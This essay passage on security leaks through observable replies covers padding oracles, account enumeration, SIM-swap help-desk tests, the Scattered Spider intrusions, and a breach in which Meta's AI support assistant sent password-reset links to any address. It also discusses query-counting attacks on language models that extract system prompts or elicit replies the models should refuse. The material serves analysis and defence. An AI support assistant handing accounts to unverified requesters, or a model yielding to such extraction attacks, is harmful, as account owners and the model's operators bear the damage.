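Because a web server does not automatically remember a visitor between pages, ASP.NET encrypted some of the information it needed, such as who had logged in, and gave it to the visitor's browser to send back with each request. If someone altered the encrypted data, the server's error code depended on whether the padding was still valid. The flaw's record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2010) gives the cause as "detailed error codes during decryption attempts".

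Duong and Rizzo showed that an attacker could use these codes to obtain a site's configuration file, which normally contained its secret keys, and then log in as any user, including the administrator. This took about 18,000 requests on average, and a second attack took fewer than 2,000. Microsoft's SharePoint and microsoft.com were affected.

Microsoft (2010) published an advisory on September 17 that recommended a temporary measure while it worked on a patch. Site owners were to show the same error page for every error and, on newer versions, add a random delay before sending it. According to Duong and Rizzo, this weakened the first attack but did nothing against the second, which made a different component send back decrypted data. Identical error pages cannot stop a leak that comes from a successful reply. A random delay also protects less well than a constant response time, because an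 attacker can repeat a request many times and average out the delays.

Microsoft released the patch on September 28. According to its bulletin, the patch made ASP.NET sign all the data it encrypted so that the server could detect changes. ASP.NET had already been authenticating its login tickets, but the security training organization SANS pointed out that it checked them only after decryption, when the padding error had already revealed information to the attacker. Krawczyk had proved nine years earlier that it is safer to encrypt data first and then authenticate the result.

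### Sensitive messages and observable differences

MITRE's catalog of software weaknesses has separate entries for two ways replies can leak information. CWE-209 covers error messages that contain sensitive information, such as a password or the location of a private file. A single message is enough to do harm, and the developer can fix it by removing the sensitive part. CWE-203 covers observable differences in behavior. Each reply may be harmless on its own, but an attacker learns something by comparing them, so the developer has to look at all the possible replies together.

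The database of Vumetric, a security company, lists the ASP.NET flaw as "information exposure through an error message", the older name of CWE-209. CWE-203 describes the mechanism better, because the error codes contained nothing secret and helped attackers only because they differed.

CWE-203 includes the narrower CWE-204, which covers differences in responses, such as the two login messages. CWE-203 also covers signals that few programmers would think of as replies. MITRE cites a hardware cryptocurrency wallet whose power consumption depended on how many screen pixels were lit, which could reveal the PIN on display.

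Such flaws are still common. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed 952 vulnerabilities under CWE-203 in July 2026, including advisories from the software platform GitHub. CVELogic's *CWE-203*, a page from another database, lists 736, one of them from June 2026. These counts include only flaws that somebody reported and classified, so they are a poor measure of how many exist.

### Finding out who has an account

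Many of these reports concern user enumeration, in which an outsider uses a service's replies to learn who has an account. Password-reset pages are a common source of this information. GCVE's entry on NocoDB, a tool for managing databases, describes a reset page that displayed an error if an email address was not registered. An attacker could submit a list of addresses and keep the ones that produced no error.

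The usual remedy is to display the same message whether or not the account exists, such as "If this address has an account, we have sent it a link." Honest users lose little, because they can check their mail. A service meant to show users who has an account cannot use this remedy. One example is contact discovery in messaging apps, where the app uploads the phone numbers in a user's address book and the server returns the ones that are registered.

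### The WhatsApp study

In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025), Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues at the University of Vienna and SBA Research tested how many phone numbers one user could look up on WhatsApp. They compiled 63 billion possible mobile numbers in 245 countries, checked them all between December 2024 and April 2025, and found 3.5 billion accounts, though WhatsApp's official figure was "more than 2 billion people".

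The Vienna team did this from a single university server with five WhatsApp accounts and made no attempt to hide. WhatsApp did not block them, apart from one temporary ban that they attribute to their own error. They could check more than 100 million numbers an hour, and at that rate the whole list takes about 26 days. In a study published in 2021, Hagen and colleagues took 34 days to check 50.5 million American numbers. The Vienna team could have checked that many in half an hour.

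A larger range of possible numbers would help only if phone companies assigned numbers from it unpredictably. Austria has about 9 million people and more than 500 billion possible mobile numbers, which would have taken the researchers nearly a year to check. But the numbers in use are concentrated in certain blocks, and the researchers cut the list to 480 million by identifying those blocks.

Revealing that a phone number is registered with WhatsApp can endanger its owner, because the app was illegal in some of the countries where the team found accounts. heise online's *3.5 Billion Accounts* reports that the team found 2.3 million accounts in China, 1.6 million in Myanmar and five in North Korea, and that users in China and Myanmar run a serious risk if the authorities find out. The server also provided a profile photo for about 57 percent of accounts worldwide. The information stays useful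 for years, since about half of the phone numbers scraped from Facebook in a leak that became public in 2021 were still active on WhatsApp.

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, took almost a year to respond properly. Gegenhuber and colleagues first warned the company in September 2024, before the study began, that these servers had little or no limit on queries. In April 2025 they reported that they had enumerated accounts on a large scale, and Meta closed the report as "not applicable". The researchers reopened it two days later, and in July they confirmed that the method still worked. In late August, days before the researchers were due to publish, Meta asked for a delay and began working with them on a fix. By early October the researchers had confirmed that the new limits worked.

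WhatsApp estimates how many different accounts each user has looked up over the lifetime of their own account, and limits that number. A simple cap on queries would have caused problems for honest users, because the app also contacts the server about people they already talk to. With the limit on different accounts, ordinary users can ask about the same few hundred contacts as often as they like, while someone working through a country's phone numbers soon reaches the limit. WhatsApp also restricted how many strangers' profile photos a user can retrieve, even public ones.

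Encrypting the lookups would not have achieved the same thing. Some methods let a server find matches without learning the numbers in an address book, which protects users from the company. Gegenhuber and colleagues note that these methods do not stop an attacker from submitting new numbers each time.

### The case for informative errors

Vague errors confuse some honest users, but MITRE gives no figure for how many give up or call support. Some programs also depend on error messages, trying several decryption keys until one produces no error. Kario acknowledges that implicit rejection, which he recommends for systems that cannot give up the old RSA padding, may break these programs because the wrong key no longer produces an error. He argues that they were never fully reliable, because a wrong key occasionally produces valid padding by chance, and that they should have had another way to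 recognize the right one.

Servers usually send a generic error message and keep the details in a private log, but writing the log can itself create a leak. In Kario's tests GnuTLS, one of the five libraries, leaked through its timing, probably because it wrote a debugging message to a log. The attacker could not see the message, but writing it seems to have affected how long the server took to reply. With the logging removed, Kario measured 34 million connections for each kind of message and found no leak. A program can avoid this problem by doing the same amount of logging for every outcome, or by sending the reply before it writes the details.

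### Whether anyone exploited these flaws

In the ROBOT study, the researchers attacked only their own dummy data and could not tell who else had tried the attack. An attacker could have secretly recorded other people's traffic to servers that relied on RSA encryption and decrypted it later. Decrypting it would have required tens of thousands of connections, which an operator might have spotted, but only by looking for them in the server's records.

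Duong and Rizzo argued that their attacks on ASP.NET, especially the faster one, would be hard to detect even for someone looking for them, because the requests were encrypted and caused no suspicious errors in the logs. Of the 700 published vulnerabilities in this class counted by Radical Notion's *CWE-203*, only one is in CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Attackers may prefer easier methods, or their attacks may have gone unnoticed, and the catalog isn't enough to tell which.

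A WhatsApp vice president said in the University of Vienna's announcement of the WhatsApp study that the company had "found no evidence of malicious actors abusing this vector". Gegenhuber and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out such abuse. Meta has records that outsiders cannot see, and may have searched them thoroughly once it took the problem seriously. But nobody at the company contacted the researchers during the months when they were looking up billions of phone numbers from an identifiable university server.

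## Test calls and breach reports: help desks staffed by people and by AI

An attacker usually needs thousands of queries to read a message by exploiting a server's padding flaw, but can take over an account with a single call to a help desk, because its agents can reset passwords and move phone numbers. The authorization check is meant to stop them from doing so for the wrong person. Researchers at Princeton University tested this check at five American phone companies.

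### Fifty requests for a new SIM card

A carrier links each mobile phone number to a SIM card, and a customer whose card is lost or faulty can ask the carrier to move the number to a new card. If an attacker persuades the carrier to move a victim's number, the victim's phone loses service and the attacker receives the victim's calls and text messages, including the one-time codes that many websites send by text. Criminals have used this attack, called a SIM swap, to steal cryptocurrency and break into bank accounts.

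Lee, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, examined how the five carriers checked the identity of prepaid customers who wanted a new SIM card. The team created ten identities and opened an account for each at every carrier, fifty accounts in all. They used each account for at least a week to build a history of calls and texts. Between May and July 2019, research assistants called customer service and asked to move each account's number to a SIM card that the team held.

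The attacker they simulated was deliberately unskilled and knew only the victim's name and phone number. The assistants followed a script, did not fake the victim's caller ID and never asked for a manager. If an agent asked something the attacker could not know, they said they had forgotten or gave a wrong answer. They still succeeded in 39 of the 50 calls, as Lee and colleagues report:

| Carrier | Numbers moved, out of 10 | What the caller had proved |
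|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Knowledge of a recent call or payment |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Knowledge of a recent call |
| Verizon | 10 | Knowledge of a recent call or payment |
| Tracfone | 6 | Nothing |
| US Mobile | 3 | Nothing |

AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon always asked for a PIN or password first. When the callers could not give one, the agents asked other questions and accepted a single correct answer, however many the caller had already failed. An outsider could influence the records of recent calls and payments without proving anything to the carrier, even though those details seem private.

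Tracfone and US Mobile asked nothing that the simulated attacker could answer. Their agents moved the number anyway in nine calls, so the carriers' software evidently did not require a completed check first. The two companies' lower totals do not show that they are safer than the others, because they accepted personal information, such as a customer's address, that the simulated attacker did not use but a real one could often find.

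Because the team made only ten calls per carrier, even a carrier that failed all ten could plausibly have a true failure rate as low as about 70 percent. The results also apply only to prepaid accounts, which made up 21 percent of US wireless connections at the time, or about 77 million. The team tried one ordinary contract account at each of the three largest carriers and found tentative signs of stricter checks, but three accounts are too few to be conclusive. But a real attacker would have been more persuasive and better informed than the research assistants, so Lee and colleagues regard their success rate as a lower bound.

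### Hints over the telephone

In about ten of the calls, eight of them to US Mobile, agents revealed account details before the caller had proved their identity. They gave part of the correct answer as a hint, such as some of the billing or email address, and said the caller would pass if they remembered the rest.

One AT&T agent told a caller the month in which the account was activated and the month of the last payment. The agent let the caller guess the day several times and, much like the lock with lamps, said whether the guesses were getting closer. A month has up to 31 days, so a caller told only "right" or "wrong" may need 31 guesses. Hearing "closer" or "further" as well lets the caller rule out about half of the remaining days with each guess, which cuts the number needed to about six.

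The agents could give these hints because the answers were on their screens. By contrast, a well-built website stores its users' passwords only in scrambled form, so even its own staff cannot read them out. Lee and colleagues recommend that carriers hide account details from agents until the customer has passed a check. They also recommend better training, but say it is not enough without technical safeguards.

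### Why extra questions made the check weaker

The carriers' long lists of questions look like layers of security, but they work as alternatives. Suppose a desk has *k* checks and a caller passes each one independently, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₖ. If passing any one of them is enough, the caller's chance of success is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ),

which can never be lower than the chance of passing the easiest check. Each additional question can only help the attacker. If the caller has to pass all of them, the chance is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ, and each additional question can only hurt.

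Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of guessing the PIN, a 1 percent chance of obtaining a texted code and a 90 percent chance of naming a recently dialed number. A desk that accepts any one of the three would let this attacker in about 90 percent of the time, while a desk that requires all three would do so about once in 11,000 tries. But if an honest customer has a 90 percent chance of passing each check, the strict desk would turn that customer away on 27 percent of calls, and the lenient one on only one call in a thousand.

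As a middle course, Lee and colleagues propose that carriers drop their insecure authentication methods, since all but one already had at least one secure method, such as a PIN or a one-time code. A caller who fails should not be able to keep trying other methods. The carrier could instead delay the swap by 24 hours and notify the customer by text or email. This would give a victim a day to object, though it would also make an honest customer wait.

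### What changed after the experiment

The team notified the carriers and their trade association in July 2019. In September the researchers called all five carriers again and asked for extra protection on a prepaid account, but none offered any beyond what the test accounts already had. In January 2020 T-Mobile told the team that it had reviewed the research and stopped using call records to identify customers.

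For more than a decade, the Federal Communications Commission had barred carriers from relying on easily available biographical details or account information to identify a customer, but only when the customer asked for call records. A SIM swap gives an attacker the customer's future calls and texts, which are far more useful than a list of old ones.

The carriers' weak checks also undermined other companies' security. Lee and colleagues examined 145 websites that sent login codes by phone and found 17 where a SIM swap alone was enough to take over an account, because the sites used text messages both to reset a forgotten password and to confirm a login. The researchers warned all 17, but nine had not fixed the problem when the published version of the study appeared in August 2020.

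### Scattered Spider's calls to company help desks

Criminals have used the same approach against large employers. FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory issued jointly with Canadian, Australian and British agencies, describes a group that targets large companies and the contractors who run their IT help desks. The group steals data and threatens to publish it, and sometimes also encrypts the victim's computers for ransom. Its members used to pose mainly as help desk staff to trick employees. The agencies added in a July 2025 update that members also pose as employees and persuade help desks to reset passwords and transfer the employee's second login factor, such as a code generator, to a device the group controls.

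According to the agencies, the group often spreads this work over several calls, using the early ones to learn what the help desk requires for a password reset and the later ones to gather that information about a particular employee. This is adaptive querying by telephone, since the callers use each answer to decide what to find out next. A help desk agent has little reason to be suspicious of the early questions, because any employee who is locked out needs to know how to get back in.

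Lee and colleagues recommend that carriers publish their procedures for verifying callers rather than keep them secret, as Kerckhoffs's principle would also suggest. If a help desk sends a one-time code to a device that the employee registered earlier, a caller who learns the procedure still lacks the device. If the desk asks for facts about the employee, a caller who learns the procedure knows which facts to look up. The agencies report that the group collects such facts from social media, commercial databases and leaked data.

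Scattered Spider has also persuaded phone carriers to move employees' numbers to its own SIM cards, which lets it receive one-time codes sent by text. An employer that sends codes this way therefore relies on the carrier's help desk as well as its own.

After breaking in, the group's members often search the victim's email and chat systems for discussion of the intrusion, and frequently join the conference calls where the company's staff plan their response. The agencies think the attackers probably do this to learn how the security team is hunting them and to find new ways in.

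This information comes from FBI investigations, as recent as June 2025. It is good evidence of how the group operates, but not of how often such calls succeed at a typical help desk, since investigators seldom hear about the ones that fail.

### Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant

The cleaning products company Clorox has described such calls in detail, but in a lawsuit against Cognizant, the contractor it blames for them. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* reports that Clorox sued in July 2025 and that Cognizant had run its help desk for more than a decade.

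Clorox alleges that on August 11, 2023, a caller posing as an employee asked for a password reset, and that the help desk agent reset two passwords without asking for proof of identity. In three calls that day, Clorox says, the caller also got the help desk to reset the employee's second login factor more than once and to change the phone number that received login codes. The attackers then allegedly used the account to identify an employee in IT security and got resets for that person's accounts in the same way, which gave them privileged access to the network.

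Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours. It still had to take its systems offline, stop manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts its damages at $380 million and says it spent $49 million on repairs. It later recovered $100 million from insurers.

From January 2023, Clorox's written rules for these calls required agents to direct callers to a tool that verified their identity and let them reset their own passwords. If the tool was unavailable, agents were to ask callers for their manager's name and their own username. Agents also had to email the employee and the manager after a reset. Clorox alleges that the agent followed none of these steps.

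The fallback questions might not have stopped a well-prepared caller, since Scattered Spider collects that kind of information in advance. The emails would have been more useful because they go to people the caller does not control. An employee notified of a reset she never requested can report it, as can a phone customer who gets a day's notice of a SIM swap. But the emails are a weak safeguard because an agent has to remember to send them. If the calls went as Clorox describes, nothing in the software stopped an agent from resetting a password before verifying the caller, just as nothing stopped the agents at Tracfone and US Mobile.

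Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it had "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It blamed the damage on Clorox's "inept internal cybersecurity system". That argument does not explain the resets, but it is fair to ask why a few of them were enough to halt production at a large manufacturer.

In March 2026, a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of Clorox's suit against Cognizant continue, according to Atkins (2026), *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*. The contract between the companies limited damages, with exceptions for gross negligence and for obligations concerning data. *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, an update from the law firm Hunton, reports that the court declined to strike the claim for about $380 million at this early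 stage. The ruling allows Clorox to pursue its claim but does not decide whether the allegations are true.

### Meta's AI support assistant

Meta (2026) announced in March that it was rolling out an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram that could answer questions and act on requests, including password resets. It typically responded in under five seconds, at any hour. Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in, starting with certain cases in the United States and Canada.

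Users had good reason to want something like this. Krebs on Security (2026), journalist Brian Krebs's news site, quoted a security blog's complaint that recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system.

On June 5 Meta's lawyers wrote to state attorneys general about a breach. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the copy sent to Nebraska, explains that people locked out of Instagram could ask the assistant to email them a password reset link. The system was supposed to reject the request if the address they gave did not match the one on the account. Instead it sent the link to whatever address the person gave, so anyone could receive a reset link for somebody else's account.

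Meta told Maine that the breach began on April 17 and that the company discovered it on May 31, more than six weeks later. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected in total, 30 of whom lived in Maine.

That figure is probably an upper bound. In the Nebraska letter, Meta counted 37 users who had no second login factor, whose passwords had been reset through the tool, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta called this an upper bound because some of those users may have reset their own passwords. If Meta compiled the overall total in the same way, Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, was wrong to describe it as "at least 20,225".

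The listing does not specify whether the total covers only Americans. Maine and Nebraska have about 1 percent of the US population, but their 67 users make up only a third of 1 percent of the total. This suggests that many victims lived in other countries, although attackers who pick valuable accounts may not spread their targets evenly.

The best-known compromised accounts were the dormant Obama White House account and those of the beauty retailer Sephora and a senior official of the US Space Force. Krebs reported that attackers had briefly defaced the White House and Space Force accounts with pro-Iranian images. The attackers also claimed to have taken short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. For most of the 20,225 people affected, nobody has established what the intruders did. Meta wrote that it did not know what personal information the intruders had accessed,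 if any, but that they could have accessed private messages, contact details and dates of birth.

### Whether two-factor authentication protected accounts

Early reports disagreed about whether the attack worked on accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires both a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone. Quartz (2026) reported that the flaw let attackers bypass two-factor authentication. Krebs reported that the attackers said their method had failed on every account that used it.

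Meta's letter supports the attackers' version. The company wrote that an intruder could log in after a reset only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Meta had reason to play the breach down and the attackers had reason to exaggerate it, so their agreement on this point is fairly convincing. People who used two-factor authentication could still find that a stranger had changed their password, which may explain some of the confusion.

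The second factor worked because it was separate from the faulty step. An attacker with the reset link still needed the owner's phone. At Clorox, by contrast, the help desk could allegedly reset both the password and the second factor, so anyone who persuaded an agent could get past both.

### A missing check or a badly designed assistant

Meta said in its letter that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended". It attributed the breach to a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to compare the two email addresses. By this account, the AI passed the request to ordinary software and never decided whether the person was entitled to a reset.

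Critics blamed Meta's decision to give a chatbot such power. In Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift called the breach a "foundational architecture failure" because Meta had let the model take privileged actions without privileged access controls. In *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison objected that Meta had let a chatbot skip the whole recovery process, and he advised companies not to let a support bot hand over an account in one step.

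These critics wrote between June 1 and June 3, before Meta had explained the cause. Some of the experts who spoke to Reuters called the attack a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a language model text that makes it disregard its developer's instructions. Willison thought it hardly qualified, and Meta's explanation supports him. If the software behind the assistant accepted any address, an attacker could simply ask without tricking the model into breaking a rule, so training the model to resist manipulation would have done little good.

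Outsiders cannot inspect Meta's code, so they have to rely on the company's account of where the bug was. That account is plausible and fits how simple the attack was, but it does not fully address Westnedge's complaint about access controls. A single missing comparison exposed every account without a second factor that the tool could reach. A tester who requested a reset with the wrong email address should have found the bug immediately.

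Meta's planned repair is in line with what the critics wanted. Before relaunching the tool, Meta intends to make Instagram's recovery system compare the address with the account's records before any reset begins, so the decision no longer depends on what the assistant passes along. Meta will also have to be careful how the repaired system refuses requests, because if it reveals that an address does not match, an attacker could use the tool to find out which email address belongs to which account. This leak, a kind of user enumeration also found on many password-reset pages, would be much less serious than a stolen account.

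### Whether people would have done better

In the Princeton experiment, human agents moved nine phone numbers without any successful check, and another 30 after a check that an outsider could prepare for. This is strong evidence against assuming, as The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* did, that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity before making a change like the one Meta's chatbot made. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, made a more careful comparison, telling Krebs that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick.

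Human agents differ from one another, so an attacker who is refused can call again and may reach a less careful one. The test callers succeeded in three of ten calls to US Mobile. If every call has the same 30 percent chance and the company keeps no record of failures, a caller who tries five times has about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once. A desk with mostly careful agents is therefore still vulnerable unless one agent's refusal carries over to the next call.

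Faulty software is usually more predictable than human agents. Once an attacker found that Meta's tool sent links to any address, anyone could use the same method against other accounts, and by May 31 instructions were circulating on the messaging service Telegram. Human agents can be just as predictable when the fault lies in the rules they follow. All 30 calls to AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon succeeded because agents followed procedures that accepted weak evidence. Results varied at Tracfone and US Mobile, where they depended on the individual agent.

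An AI assistant also removes a practical limit on the number of attacks. If outsiders took over all 20,225 accounts, they averaged about 460 a day for 44 days. At a telephone desk, an agent would have had to handle each of those conversations, and somebody might have noticed the extra calls. The number of accounts is a poor guide to the damage, however, as Clorox attributes losses of $380 million to the accounts of two employees.

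None of these breach reports shows which kind of desk is easier to fool, because that requires knowing the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. Meta's total would imply a much higher success rate if attackers had made 21,000 requests than if they had made two million. Clorox has described only the calls that led to its breach. Both cases also became public for reasons unrelated to how typical they were. Reporters picked up the Meta attack after hackers took over well-known accounts and shared instructions on Telegram, and the details of the Clorox calls came out because the company sued. The Princeton team could report a success rate because it knew how many calls it had made, but that rate covers only phone companies in 2019. A fair comparison would give the same test requests to human agents and to an AI assistant with the same powers.

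### How quickly each was repaired

Software has a clear advantage over human staff once a company knows about a problem. Meta disabled the assistant on the day it identified the attacks, canceled all outstanding reset links and required the owners of affected accounts to prove their identity before logging in again. Whittaker noted reports that accounts were still being hijacked a few days later, so the fix may have been less complete than Meta believed. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee whose accounts were among those compromised, told Reuters that getting one reinstated took her about five to ten minutes.

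Changing what people do takes longer. Clorox says it updated its reset rules in January 2023 and that its service desk manager met Cognizant's managers every week, but it alleges that an agent ignored the rules that August. T-Mobile had stopped accepting call records as identification by January 2020, about six months after the Princeton team's warning.

The attacks on Instagram went on for more than six weeks before Meta noticed them, on the same day that instructions spread on Telegram. In its March announcement, Meta had described another AI system that stopped an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Although Meta could change software in a day, it had taken almost a year to act on the researchers' warnings about WhatsApp.

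Switching off the assistant also left users with less help, because Meta had introduced it partly to make up for a lack of human support. In 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the attack, people whose accounts had been stolen said they couldn't take the problem to a person.

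## Counting the information in a language model's replies

A router that confirms half of a PIN gives the same kind of help every time, so counting the remaining codes shows how many guesses an attack might need. But a chatbot's reply might contain a whole secret, a vague clue or nothing useful. Researchers compare such replies on one scale using a measure from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

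### Measuring a hint in bits

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. Each such answer halves the number of candidates, so identifying a secret with *K* equally likely values takes log₂ *K* bits. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so identifying it takes about 13.3 bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *T* is what the attacker wants to know and *Z* is the reply, it is

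I(*Z*;*T*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *Z*),

where H(*T*) is the attacker's uncertainty before the reply, in bits, and H(*T* | *Z*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result is zero if the reply has nothing to do with the secret, and it can never be larger than H(*T*).

On the plain four-digit lock, a first try gives the attacker only about 0.0015 bits, because the red light is almost certain. With a lamp over each digit, a first try gives about 1.9 bits, more than a thousand times as much. Unreliable answers give less information. If a chatbot answers a yes-or-no question about a secret correctly nine times out of ten, and the attacker can't tell which answers are wrong, each answer gives about 0.53 bits instead of 1. The number of bits per query is the average for one reply.

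### A bound that fails for yes-or-no questions

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) applied this measure to attacks on language models in *Bits Leaked per Query*. They treat everything a service shows in response to one request as a single signal, *Z*. It always includes the answer, and may include the reasoning trace or the probabilities the model assigned to the words it chose. The target *T* might be the text of a system prompt, or whether the model will comply with a request it ought to refuse. Kaneko began to wonder about the risk when DeepSeek started showing users its model's reasoning, according to *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an announcement from the researchers' university, MBZUAI.

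Their main theorem concerns an attacker who accepts a probability ε of being wrong and learns at most *I* bits per query. It states that the attacker needs at least

*N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*

queries. For a 1 percent error, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6.

The theorem is false. If *T* is the one-bit answer to a yes-or-no question and one reply reveals it exactly, then *I* = 1 and a single query is enough, but the formula requires 6.6. The formula also overestimates the number of queries when replies are unreliable. If each reply is independently right 90 percent of the time, the formula requires 13 queries for a 1 percent error, but an attacker who asks five times and takes the majority answer is wrong only 0.86 percent of the time.

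The proof starts correctly from Fano's inequality, a standard result linking how often a guess is wrong to how much information the guesser has. The inequality implies that the attacker must collect at least H(*T*), the size of the secret in bits, minus the uncertainty that the permitted errors leave. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that this leftover uncertainty is less than log₂(1/ε), and then conclude that the attacker must collect at least log₂(1/ε) bits. This conclusion does not follow, and it omits H(*T*).

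Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give the correct form for a question with two equally likely answers. The attacker must collect at least

1 − H₂(ε) bits, where H₂(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

For a 1 percent error this comes to 0.92 bits, so the attacker needs at least one query at 1 bit per query, or ten at 0.1 bit. The faulty formula gives 7 and 67 instead.

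Kaneko and Baldwin also claim that a well-designed attack can match their bound. Their argument for this contains a separate mistake, because it equates mutual information with a different quantity. For the chatbot that is right nine times out of ten, this other quantity is about 2.5 bits, but a yes-or-no answer can hold at most one bit.

Kaneko and Baldwin kept the theorem in the version of their paper published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where the paper received a spotlight. They stated on the conference's checklist that their proofs were complete and correct. *SPORE*, an April 2026 study by Cui, Yue and colleagues that included GPT-5.4, reused the bound without correcting it.

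### Secrets with many possible values

The paper has another version of the bound, for a secret with *K* equally likely values, and this one does follow from Fano's inequality:

*N* ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*.

For a secret with 2¹⁰⁰ possible values and a 1 percent error rate, the top line is 0.99 × 100 − 1 = 98, so the attacker needs at least 98 queries at 1 bit each, or 980 at 0.1 bit. For a secret twice as long, the minimum at 1 bit each rises to 197. The general formula gives 7 queries at 1 bit whatever the length, which is a valid minimum for long secrets but much too low to be useful. At this error rate, the formula can be wrong only for secrets with fewer than about 210 values, which may be why the mistake was easy to overlook.

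When every reply is yes or no, *I* cannot exceed 1 bit, so the bound gives a firm minimum number of queries. Manger's padding attack comes close to that minimum, using about one query per bit of the key. A language model's reply can carry much more than 1 bit, since it can quote an entire system prompt. If *I* is 100 bits, the bound guarantees only that the attacker must ask at least once.

The formula also assumes that all *K* values are equally likely. A system prompt in ordinary English is far more predictable than a random string of the same length, so an attacker has fewer bits to collect than the prompt's length suggests.

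Adaptive querying complicates the count further because a reply can reveal more later in an attack than at the start. The lamp over one wheel of the lock gives 0.47 bits on the first try, but a full bit once the attacker has narrowed that digit to two candidates. Scarlett and Cevher advise care with adaptive questions for this reason. The bound still holds if *I* is the most that any reply could reveal at any stage, but that maximum is much harder to measure than an average.

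### Seven models at four levels of disclosure

Kaneko and Baldwin tested their theory on GPT-4o mini (which they label GPT-4), DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 and two versions of Meta's Llama 4. The three tasks were recovering a system prompt, getting a reply that the model should have refused, and recovering a text that the researchers had tried to make the model forget. According to the paper's description of the set-up, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 were used only in the refusal task. A recovered text counted as a success if it scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of similarity to the original. In the refusal task, a reply counted as a success if a safety classifier flagged it as harmful.

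The attacker could make up to 2,000 queries and saw the answer alone, the answer with probabilities, the answer with the reasoning trace, or all three. Attacks that adapted to the replies took about a thousand queries with answers alone, about a hundred with probabilities added, and a few dozen with the reasoning trace.

These figures are only orders of magnitude. The paper's conclusion describes a fall in the median number of queries for the refusal task "from thousands of queries to tens", although attacks were capped at two thousand queries. The results section gives a smaller saving, roughly a factor of ten, from showing both extra signals. The cap also makes it impossible to tell how many queries the slowest attacks would have needed, and most of those attacks probably had only the answers to work with.

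The researchers counted queries directly, so the comparison does not depend on the faulty theorem. It is good evidence that showing more reduced the number of queries an attack needed on these models, but weaker evidence about the effect of revealing a trace that the model would have written anyway. The researchers told GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models to write out their reasoning, and this instruction may have changed how the models behaved as well as what the attacker saw.

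Kaneko and Baldwin then plotted the number of queries against their estimate of bits per query, on logarithmic axes. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. For adaptive attacks, the seven models' average slopes were between −1.03 and −0.97. For attacks that ignored the replies, they were between −0.32 and 0.26, so extra information helped those attackers little or not at all.

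Kaneko and Baldwin write that none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1, with every p-value above 0.05, but the table beside that text gives 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. The contradiction remains in the published version. It does little to weaken the result, since the table summarizes about twenty regressions and about one would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance.

The researchers also found that models leaked less information when set to choose words more predictably. By the researchers' inverse law, halving the leakage only doubles the number of queries an attack needs, although they call the increase exponential.

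### Why the estimates cannot set a safe limit

MBZUAI suggests treating leakage as a budget. If a service discloses *I* bits per query and allows *N* queries an hour, an attacker can learn at most *N* × *I* bits an hour. This limit holds if *I* is a maximum, but Kaneko and Baldwin's estimates are designed to give a minimum. They trained a small language model to detect links between the signals and successful attacks, and their estimates exclude any links it misses.

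In *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, Politis and Pappas (2026) review claims about models split between a user's device and a remote server. Some of these claims relied on one of the estimators that Kaneko and Baldwin used. Politis and Pappas illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which the estimating network always outputs zero. The estimated leakage is then zero, even when the signal is an exact copy of a secret with 256 possible values and therefore leaks all 8 bits.

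Suppose a developer estimates that each query leaks 0.1 bits of a 100-bit secret, when the true figure is 1 bit. The developer might allow each user 500 queries, expecting to reveal no more than 50 bits, but an attacker could have the whole secret after about 100 queries.

It is also unclear what the estimates measure for the refusal task. In the theorem, *T* is a fact settled before the attack begins, but in the experiment it was a classifier's verdict on the model's reply. Anyone who has the answer can run the classifier on it, so the answer alone determines *T*, and a reasoning trace cannot add information about *T*. The trace may well have helped attackers choose their next query, but the mutual information between one reply and its verdict does not measure that help.

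MBZUAI acknowledges that the leakage figures are approximations and that real services have other signals, such as response times, that the study left out.

### Secrets that appear only in the reasoning

No one appears to have independently replicated the experiment. Other researchers have studied what reasoning traces reveal, but they mostly count how often private information appears, without converting it into bits or queries. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), researchers told models to use placeholders instead of personal details in their reasoning. The models still used at least one real detail between 19 and 78 percent of the time.

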